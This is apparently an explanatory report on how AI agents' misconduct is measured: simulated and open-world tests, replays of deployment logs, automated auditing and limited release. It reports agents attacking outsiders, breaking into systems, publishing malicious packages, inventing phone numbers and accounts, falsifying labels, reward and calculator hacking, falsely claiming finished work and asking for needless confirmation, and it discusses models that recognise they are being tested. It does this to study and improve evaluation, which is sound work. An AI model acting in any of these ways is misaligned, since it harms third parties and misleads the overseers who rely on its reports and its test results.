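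GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Astra did, yet it attacked the most, so a forecaster who took asking as a sign of caution would have wrongly expected it to attack the least. The attack rate also depends on what reply the agent gets when it asks. A person who replied "no" would probably have stopped some of the attacks. An operator who is asleep or has set up an automatic reply would leave the agent in much the same position as AISI's test did.

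AISI's main caveat is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence about real deployments. AISI also examined only a narrow range of misconduct, so a low rate of that misconduct would not have ruled out other kinds.

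Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercises have the same weakness. Anthropic notes that messages from simulated people can read as though a language model wrote them, which gives an attentive model good evidence that the scenario may not be real. It also warns against using the results to rank its models precisely, because the results depend on details of the AI that creates the scenarios. The sample is also too small for precise comparisons. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm at almost the same rate, but with 150 runs, chance alone could easily shift the measured gap between them by ten percentage points.

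### How a simulation can differ from deployment

Engineers who train robots in simulators have long known that a robot can walk perfectly on a simulated floor and fall over on a real one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose treating the testing and training of language-model agents as the same problem. They define the gap as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

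where $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), and $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same measurement taken in the simulation and in reality. If the measurement is the rate of forbidden actions, this is the difference $p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{dep}}$ between a test environment and a deployment.

To find the source of the gap, Liu and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It specifies what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment changes after each action, and what reward follows. A simulation can be wrong about any of these. Liu and colleagues study how well agents perform, so the last column below extends their scheme to forbidden actions.

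| Part of the simulation | What deployment may add | How this could change the rate of forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Typing errors, irrelevant text, other languages, faulty transcriptions | The agent may miss a limit that was easy to see in the test |
| Actions | Many overlapping tools with similar names | The agent may find a forbidden route that the test lacked |
| Consequences | Delays, partial failures, incomplete data | The agent may try a forbidden route because a permitted tool has failed |
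| Rewards | Fees, waiting time and other costs | The agent may have more reason to take a shortcut, or less reason to keep trying |

A minor difference in what the agent observes can have a large effect on its behavior. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of tool calls when the user wrote in English and 28.5% when the user wrote in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a field in the user's language when the software accepted only English. An evaluator who tested only in English would have had no reason to expect the increase in errors.

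A simulation can let an agent do more than the real environment would, or less. If a simulated website lets an agent open an account with a single command, the test will probably overstate how often agents get that far. On the real PyPI, Mythos 5 took more than 1,000 actions trying to open an account. A simulation that leaves out a real service's weaknesses removes routes that an agent might otherwise take.

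Consequences are especially hard to simulate when they depend on people. In AISI's July incident, a real maintainer refused the malicious change. In a simulation, a language model generates the maintainer's response, and it may accept malicious changes more or less often than a real maintainer would. This affects how many attacks succeed more than how many the agent attempts, so reporting the two separately would help. The 29.2% for Astra counts completed attacks.

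Zero Energy had a similar limitation. It ran automatic security software but had no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It also had no real users, no cloud services and none of the outdated systems that accumulate in most companies. The lack of a security team makes an attack easier, but the lack of users and old systems may make it harder, because human attackers often exploit both. Nobody can tell from the simulation alone which effect is larger.

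Liu and colleagues recommend a remedy from robotics called domain randomisation, in which researchers randomly vary the simulator's details. For example, a robot might practise on floors with many levels of friction. Similarly, an agent could work on many versions of the internet, with different response times, website rules and personalities among the people it meets.

The statistical case for varying the simulation is strong. Suppose an evaluator can afford 500 runs and the true rate of attacks averages 12%, but differs between plausible simulations with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8 percentage points. With $K$ simulations and $n$ runs in total, the typical error of the average is about

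$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Doing all 500 runs in one simulation gives an error of about 8 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of simulation. Splitting them evenly across ten simulations reduces the error to about 3 points. This calculation assumes that reality resembles the simulations on average. If the same language model writes all ten, they may all have maintainers who are too polite or websites that are too easy to use, and averaging won't remove that shared bias.

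A small amount of real data can help with such shared faults. Roboticists use real measurements to learn how to correct a simulator's predictions, an approach they call grounding. An evaluator could likewise compare simulated maintainers' replies with real maintainers' responses to suspicious contributions. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a research direction but do not report trying it on agents.

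### An experiment with two factors

A simulation lets an evaluator change one thing at a time, which was not possible in the July incident at AISI. Misconfigured instructions had made the task look unsolvable in some runs. According to OpenAI, the instructions also did not explain what agents could use the open internet for, although they identified the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems that they could not. Either fault may have contributed to the attacks, but the incident alone is not enough to tell how much.

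An evaluator could separate them by running the same agent in four conditions. The task would be either solvable or impossible, and the instructions would either state that everything on the internet is off limits or leave this out. Each condition gets 50 runs, and each run starts with a fresh simulated internet so that no agent can find what another has left behind. Suppose the agent attacks an outsider this often (the numbers are invented):

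| | Task solvable | Task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits stated** | 1 of 50 (2%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| **Limits not stated** | 3 of 50 (6%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

Leaving out the limits raises the rate by 18 points (95% interval 9 to 27), averaged over both kinds of task. Making the task impossible raises it by 28 points on average (95% interval 19 to 37).

The experiment can also show whether the two faults make each other worse. Leaving out the limits adds 32 points when the task is impossible but only 4 when it is solvable. The difference between those differences, which statisticians call the interaction, is

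$$I = (0.48 - 0.16) - (0.06 - 0.02) = 0.28,$$

and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{50}} \approx 0.096,$$

where $p_c$ is the rate in condition $c$. The 95% interval runs from 9 to 47 points. An interaction almost certainly exists here, but it could be minor or enormous. Its interval is twice as wide as those of the two average effects, so an evaluator who wanted to know it equally well would need four times as many runs.

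The experiment doesn't show whether stating the limits helps on solvable tasks. The difference between one attack in 50 runs with stated limits and three in 50 without is well within chance. This uncertainty matters because most tasks in ordinary use are presumably solvable. If 99% of an agent's tasks were solvable with unstated limits, and the rest were impossible, the forecast attack rate in deployment would be $0.99 \times 6\% + 0.01 \times 48\% \approx 6.4\%$. Almost all of that comes from the three attacks in 50 runs, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 16%.

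To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs in each condition. For a measure that halves the rate of attacks, this gives:

| Rate without the measure | Rate with it | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
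| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

Fifty runs per condition can therefore detect little except changes in behaviour that is already common. AISI's edit to Astra's instructions reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%, a 30-fold drop, and AISI's roughly 1,000 runs leave no real doubt about the drop. With 50 runs before the edit and 50 after, an evaluator would have had only about an even chance of a statistically significant result.

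Simulated runs of short tasks can be cheap enough to collect in large numbers. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a simulated research task in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It did so in none of the 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm this would cause. An experiment with 50 runs in each condition would most likely have found no falsified labels in either. By contrast, a Zero Energy run took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours and cost \$429, so 10,000 of them would cost more than \$4 million.

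The two-factor experiment has a confounder that more runs can't remove. Making a task impossible may also make the agent suspect that it is being tested. When OpenAI tested Astra on hard hacking tasks with a tempting out-of-scope target nearby, much of the model's reasoning about the evaluation concerned whether the task was impossible on purpose. A higher attack rate on impossible tasks could therefore come from something like frustration or from a belief that the environment isn't real. An evaluator could add a third kind of task that is solvable but so hard that the agent usually fails. If attacks are as common on these tasks as on impossible ones, impossibility itself is probably not the cause.

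Evaluators also need to test more than two versions of the wording of the limits. AISI's July instructions stated some limits and omitted others, so they fit neither row of the design. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder worked better immediately before an action than a few turns earlier, which suggests that timing matters too. Each extra version adds 50 runs per kind of task, so evaluators will have to choose the few that resemble what users write.

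### Open-world evaluation

A simulated world contains only what its creators or their language models can imagine. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for giving agents a small number of long tasks in the real world and studying what happens in detail. They classify an evaluation by five criteria:

- openness, or whether the agent works with live users, services or platforms instead of in a sandbox;
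- complexity and duration, or whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many interdependent steps;
- the number of tasks, which should be small enough for close inspection;
- human intervention, or whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test;
- the method of evaluation, which should rely mainly on reading logs instead of on a single score.

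No single criterion determines whether an evaluation is open-world. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues count this as an open-world evaluation, even though the agents worked in a sandbox, because it was one long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment.

They think ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. A task specified precisely enough to grade automatically is also easy to train on, so a high score may not carry over to other work. An agent may also fail a task it could otherwise have done because it was blocked by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A person can solve the CAPTCHA for the agent in one long run, but not in hundreds of benchmark tasks.

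For the first trial in a planned series called CRUX, the researchers asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle the bureaucracy, including security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the harness from the gym case, and had broad control of a virtual Mac along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts.

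The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about \$1,000 in model use. The agent spent \$25 of that on building and submitting the app, and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable, either because Apple requires a human at certain points or because OpenClaw crashed. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of where it had stored the login details it needed. After asking for help, it got access another way, with a key it already had.

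The logs recorded two further actions that nobody had predicted, of which only the second was welcome. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction, instead of asking as it had about the login details. Later, without prompting, it handed the routine checks to subagents (further agents it started itself) and shortened its own notes, which cut the running cost from \$35 an hour to \$3. Someone who knew only that Apple had accepted the app would not have known about either action, or that the app's sound switch does nothing.

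To contain the agent, Kapoor and colleagues ran it in a virtual machine, checked on it daily and relied on the human approval that Apple requires before an app goes public. The approval protected the public from a harmful app, but the daily checks could not have caught the phone number in time, because the agent built and submitted the app in less than an hour. The researchers now recommend having another agent watch the log in real time.

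They also told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help. This does little harm to a measurement of capability, because an agent that gets an app into the store has shown it can do so, whether or not it believes it is being tested. But it makes the invented phone number harder to interpret. The researchers suspect that their instructions encouraged the agent to avoid asking for help, even if that meant making something up.

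### A shop and a village

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, gave Claude the broad task of running a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. By Anthropic's account, the shop lost money in its first month in 2025. Customers talked Claude into discounts, and for a while it told them to pay into an account that didn't exist.

The agents that invented the account and the phone number each needed a detail they didn't have and supplied a plausible one. They used different models and harnesses for different work, so this is some evidence of a general habit. Such an error is easy to miss in a simulation, where the simulator may accept any phone number or account.

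In the AI Village, several agents work together on open-ended goals using real computers with internet access. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents there tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Nobody had given these agents a hacking task or switched off their safeguards. The strangers they tried to email were part of the environment simply because the agents had email accounts, much as the stranger on the gym's waiting list was part of Andrew's.

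Kapoor and colleagues surveyed open-world evaluations and found that reward hacking was common when agents ran without supervision. Agents stayed on course for a long time in well-organised coding projects but were unreliable when they operated a computer by sight. Human help often determined whether a run succeeded. Reported costs ranged from under \$100 to tens of thousands and were not clearly related to task difficulty.

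### Objections to single runs

A single success gives a very weak estimate of reliability. If an agent publishes an app on its only try, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is at least 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because they want to find the upper limit of what agents can do, as an early warning of what may soon be common, and one success can be enough for that. Four weeks before publishing, they warned Apple that agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

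A single run is more informative about an unwanted behaviour if the behaviour occurs. The invented phone number shows that agents sometimes give false information. If the agent had given none, the true rate could still have been as high as 95%.

Even the positive finding is easy to overinterpret, because reviewers look through a log for anything odd. Suppose an agent could misbehave in 100 different ways, each with an independent 2% chance of appearing in a run. About 87% of runs would contain at least one misbehavior. A reviewer who found an invented phone number in one run might conclude that agents often invent phone numbers, even though this would happen in only 2% of runs. A forecaster would do better to predict that the next long run will contain some surprise of this general kind than to predict another invented phone number.

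Critics also object that nobody can repeat such an evaluation. Apple may change its rules, and future agents may find descriptions of the earlier run online. Kapoor and colleagues reply that the standardisation that makes benchmarks repeatable also helps make them unlike real work. They have published the complete logs of their trial so that others can check their conclusions and look for things they missed. Publishing the logs is a good answer to doubts about what happened in that run, but it doesn't help estimate how often the same thing would happen again. The logs of a long run can also contain hundreds of millions of tokens, so even careful reviewers may overlook something important.

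Because the researchers were willing to help the agent, it is unclear how much of the success was its own. To address this, they record when, why and how each person intervened, and separate obstacles in the environment from failures of the agent. They admit that this takes judgement, for example in blaming the crash on OpenClaw and not on the agent. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, because an unattended agent would have stopped at the crash either way.

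Two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do, so Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that open-world evaluations can rank models. They also do not want to replace benchmarks. An evaluator could use a few real runs to discover unexpected behaviour, then recreate the situation in a simulation and count how often the behaviour recurs. For example, it would be easy to study how often agents invent missing information by giving them simulated forms that ask for details they don't have.

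### What each design can predict

The designs differ most in whether they can produce a rate and whether they can reveal behaviour that their designers hadn't imagined.

| Design | What it can predict | What it leaves uncertain | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | How often an agent succeeds at a defined task under those conditions | Whether it would act against outsiders, and how it would fare against human defenders | Long runs are expensive, and a fault in the seal can change the task |
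| Simulated outside world | How often an agent attempts out-of-scope actions in the simulated situation, and large differences between models | The rate in deployment, especially if the agent notices the simulation | Many runs, and a simulator that may get people and services wrong |
| Simulation with two factors, 50 runs per condition | Which of two conditions has a large effect on common behaviour | Effects on rare behaviour, and the exact size of an interaction | At least 200 runs for each model |
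| Open network with many runs | How often an agent acts against real outsiders under the test's conditions | The rate for other tasks and instructions | Real attacks on real people |
| Open-world evaluation | That a task or a kind of misconduct is possible in real conditions | How often either will happen, and which model is safer | Days of expert reading, and some risk to outsiders |

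## Tests built from deployment records and past incidents

Sealed networks, simulated worlds and open-world tasks all require someone to design the situation the agent faces. Developers can instead put a new model into one of the millions of situations recorded from ordinary use of earlier models.

### How a replay works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would also have removed the stranger from the gym's waiting list. They take the complete log of Andrew's run and cut it just before the cancellation, after the agent had discovered that the software let it cancel other people's places. A cancellation on the gym's real website would remove a real person from the list, so they build a copy of the site or have a language model write its responses. Then they let the new model continue from the cut, perhaps 200 times. A person or another model reads each continuation and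 records whether the agent cancelled the place, asked Andrew first or left the list alone.

If the agent cancelled the place in 30 of the 200 continuations, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 21%. Writing $h$ for the part of the record before the cut, this is an estimate of

$$P(\tau \in F \mid h),$$

the chance of a forbidden action once the agent is in this situation. The result depends on where the evaluator cuts. If they cut right after Andrew's first message, many continuations would never find the flaw, and the rate would be lower. If they cut after the agent had announced that it was about to cancel, the rate would be close to 100% and the evaluator would learn almost nothing.

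An evaluator with enough computing power for 100,000 replays could replay one record 100,000 times to learn a great deal about a single situation, or replay 100,000 randomly chosen records once each to get the average rate of a behavior in ordinary use. OpenAI has mostly replayed large numbers of ordinary records once each, while Anthropic has replayed the records of a few serious incidents many times.

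### Forecasts from ordinary conversations

In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers proposed replaying ordinary traffic, which they called "production evaluations". They and several colleagues then tested how well such replays forecast what a model does after release. For that study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the researchers automatically removed identifying details. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

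Each sampled conversation was cut off after one of the user's messages, and the new model wrote a single reply in place of the old model's. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about what a tool had returned.

The strictest test concerned GPT-5.4, whose behaviour the team forecast by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at how it had behaved. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

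| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
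| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the team anticipated that false claims about tools would triple, but its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. Across all three releases that the team forecast, half of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of 1.5.

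A forecaster could also assume that each behaviour's rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score across all 20 was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were more accurate on eight. This comparison matters most for a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

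OpenAI's older tests also used real conversations, but only difficult ones in which earlier models had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The older tests were also worse than replays of ordinary conversations at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in seven. The gap was much narrower when smaller changes were included, with the replays right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

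To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the reconstruction. Flaws in the reconstruction explained most of the largest errors, perhaps because the team had run the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. With a perfect reconstruction, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

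The team also ran an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. The search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, though the researchers worked this out only afterwards. The same search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000. They assume that the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, but the only case that supports this is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

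OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is of a risky kind, and a catastrophic failure happens in one in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. A random sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing the failure. A sample of 100,000 risky conversations would contain about ten failures, and dividing their rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all traffic. However, the evaluator has to know which kind of conversation is risky, and that is often what they are trying to find out.

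OpenAI now uses replays before releases. In April 2026, it replayed recent conversations with GPT-5.4 to test GPT-5.5. It cautioned that the results reflect one point in time because traffic changes.

### Whether models recognise a replay

A replayed conversation contains what a real person wrote, so it has few signs of being a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was 98.9% to 100%, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

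The pattern was similar in GPT-5.2's reasoning, which referred to being tested for good behaviour in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. For replays, $w_{\text{test}}$ and $w_{\text{dep}}$ are nearly equal, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested should barely distort the forecast.

This comparison ran GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that their style differs from its own. The result also covers only chat, where the user's words make up much of the model's input.

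### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original run. Restoring them exactly is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model use the live ones is too risky. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent.

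The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past commands and their responses. It could also read from network services but not change them. If the new agent repeated a command from the original run, the simulator could return the same result, including a brief outage. These details matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

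Another copy of GPT-5.4 tested the simulator's realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and trying to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more in most categories when it replayed the same work, but Williams and colleagues don't report whether this forecast came true. So far, there is better evidence that the simulated tools are realistic than that replays accurately predict how a new agent will behave.

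### Turning failures into tests

During limited internal use, OpenAI's long-running model, the one that published its results on GitHub, did things that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from these failures. It says that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely once people were using it again, but gives no figures.

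Before restoring access, OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without good reason. It tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

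OpenAI cautions that a replay does not always reproduce the original action, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. An evaluator testing a fix therefore needs to replay the unfixed version too, to learn how often the action recurs without the fix. If it recurs in 30% of those replays, there is a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) that the action won't appear in any of five replays of the fixed version, even if the fix does nothing. With 20 replays, the chance falls to less than 0.1%.

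Another weakness of tests built from incidents is that developers know exactly what the tests contain. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on an OpenAI test that recreated the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack and tempted the model to cheat on hard problems. The AI publication Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the attack, was not encouraged that specific misbehaviours fell from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to about zero in Astra.

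His doubt is reasonable, because a developer can train a model out of one recognisable behaviour without changing the tendency that produced it. In OpenAI's simulations of ordinary coding work, behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to was still about half as common in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement is much smaller than the one on the incident test. Developers could reduce the problem by training on some incidents and keeping others only for testing.

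### Which parts of an incident were typical

The record of a single incident doesn't show whether the agent behaved typically. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation in which its internal research model mistook the real internet for a replica, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, so this mistake was typical. The model's later decision to stop was unusual, recurring within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

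The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if the model's decisions to continue or stop are strongly linked, a run that doesn't stop early may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also put other models into the moments just before three of the attacks and recorded how often each model held back on its next turn. The figures are approximate:

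| Moment replayed | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 is about to commit to publishing its malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| The internal model is about to turn to neighbouring machines | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 has just found the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 always held back when the package incident was replayed, but almost never did in another situation. An evaluator who had replayed only the package incident would have thought it the safer of the two new models.

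Part of the newer models' advantage arises because Anthropic chose moments when the original model had gone wrong. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may have their own weaknesses in situations that they would get into by themselves and that nobody has recorded. Anthropic adds that a model continuing from another model's actions for a single turn may not behave as it would in its own run.

The rates also depend on what the evaluator counts. Mythos 5 went ahead with its plan on the next turn in about 77% of these replays. The experiment with added signs of reality started from the same action, but Anthropic let the model continue for five turns and counted actions outside the sandbox. Without any added signs, that rate was about 45%.

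### Automated auditing

Anthropic uses an automated auditor to see complete runs instead of continuations. The auditor is a language model that receives a description of a scenario, plays the people and tools in it, and adapts the situation as the tested model responds. Another model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has released a version of this software, called Petri, that is simpler than the one it uses internally. Bloom, another of its public tools, takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios meant to bring it out.

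Mythos 5's 82% rate of severe harm in the impossible capture-the-flag exercise came from runs with this auditor, not from replays of the real incidents. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, including faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system, so a run with one invented identity counts as much as a run with several break-ins. With 150 runs, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 is 75% to 87%.

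This is hard to square at first with Anthropic's search of real tests, which found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs. As with the office agent, though, a rare event can still be the usual response to a rare situation. Six break-ins are what one would expect in any of these cases:

| Runs that reached a dangerous situation | Share of those that led to a break-in |
|---|---|
| About 7 | 82% |
| 60 | 10% |
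| 600 | 1% |

All three fit the overall rate of one in 23,500, but if a faulty setup put another 1,000 runs into the dangerous situation, there would be about 820 break-ins in the first case and ten in the last.

We don't know which case is true, and we can't determine it from the 82% figure, because only one of the six runs used Mythos 5, the test counted harms other than break-ins, and the auditor was trying to provoke harmful behavior. The fourth incident, which was not among the 141,006 runs, brings the total to seven.

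Pre-release auditing had not alerted Anthropic to misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. An auditor can produce many variations on a scenario, but a person usually has to think of the scenario first.

Anthropic had one faint warning from its alignment tests, in which the final Mythos 5 model, trained without practice on impossible tasks, did slightly worse than a version trained with it. But the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found the final model much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

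After the incidents, the auditor could measure one of the faults, biased reasoning, quite clearly. Anthropic had it run 12 scenarios designed to provoke this fault and scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, compared with 2.8 for a version trained on a broader set of such practice tasks.

Even this score is a poor predictor of which model will do the most damage. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the capture-the-flag exercises. Biased reasoning may do less harm when a model is less persistent or less skilled.

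### Limited release

A developer can also give a new model to a small group of users before its full release and study how it behaves. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2, comparing it with other models among some ChatGPT users. In large samples of that traffic, GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6% of the time, under a broad definition that includes sounding more confident than its reasoning justified. OpenAI reports that this rate was well below GPT-5.1's and slightly below GPT-5's.

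In a limited release, people respond to the new model itself. They may trust it with harder jobs or argue with its answers, so the records contain situations that replaying old conversations would miss. The agent also works with real services, including any faults in them that no one has found yet.

The harm is also real, and limiting the number of users doesn't necessarily contain it. OpenAI's long-running model reached a public website while OpenAI was still restricting it to internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before employees could use it, thereby treating internal use as a release with its own risks.

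A small release also provides little evidence about rare behaviour. OpenAI reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access to the long-running model. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs this covers, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate. Employees also probably give an agent different work than the public would.

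### Situations that no record contains

The main objection to all these methods is that records contain only what earlier models met. A more capable model can reach new situations and take actions that no earlier model could. If a share $\varepsilon$ of its runs reach a situation that the records lack, the rate of forbidden actions is

$$p_{\text{dep}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{seen}} + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{unseen}},$$

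where $p_{\text{seen}}$ is the rate in runs that stay within recorded situations and $p_{\text{unseen}}$ the rate in the others. Replays can estimate only $p_{\text{seen}}$. Suppose that this is 0.01%, that 1% of runs reach something new, and that 10% of those include a forbidden action. The true rate is then about 0.11%, or 11 times the forecast. If a recorded situation merely becomes more common, an evaluator can give it more weight, but no weighting helps with a situation that never occurred.

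Results from chat make the objection look weaker. The change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accounted for errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models produced forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. So even conversations with much weaker models were useful for predicting the behavior of models released two or three years later. Because WildChat is public, outside researchers can also make rough forecasts without a company's private data.

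But in chat, most of the situation comes from the user, and people's questions change slowly, whereas an agent on a long run creates much of the situation through its own actions. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

In the GitHub case, earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so their records stop there. If OpenAI had replayed one of those records up to that point and let the new model continue, the model would probably have kept trying, which would have been a useful warning. A replay of a single turn would have missed the hour of attempts that followed. A simulated sandbox would also have lacked the weakness the model eventually found, unless the simulator happened to produce it.

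The message board used by OpenAI's agents is an even clearer example. Records from before May 2026 could not have shown how an agent responds when hundreds of others ask it for help. Records from then on contained such messages, and OpenAI could have replayed them with each new model to see how often it joined in, if someone had recognised the board as a situation worth testing.

Evaluators can let a replay run for many steps so that the new model's actions can lead to new situations. But as the replay diverges from the original run, the simulator has fewer recorded responses to copy and must generate more of its own. This makes the replay least reliable in the new situations that evaluators most want to see.
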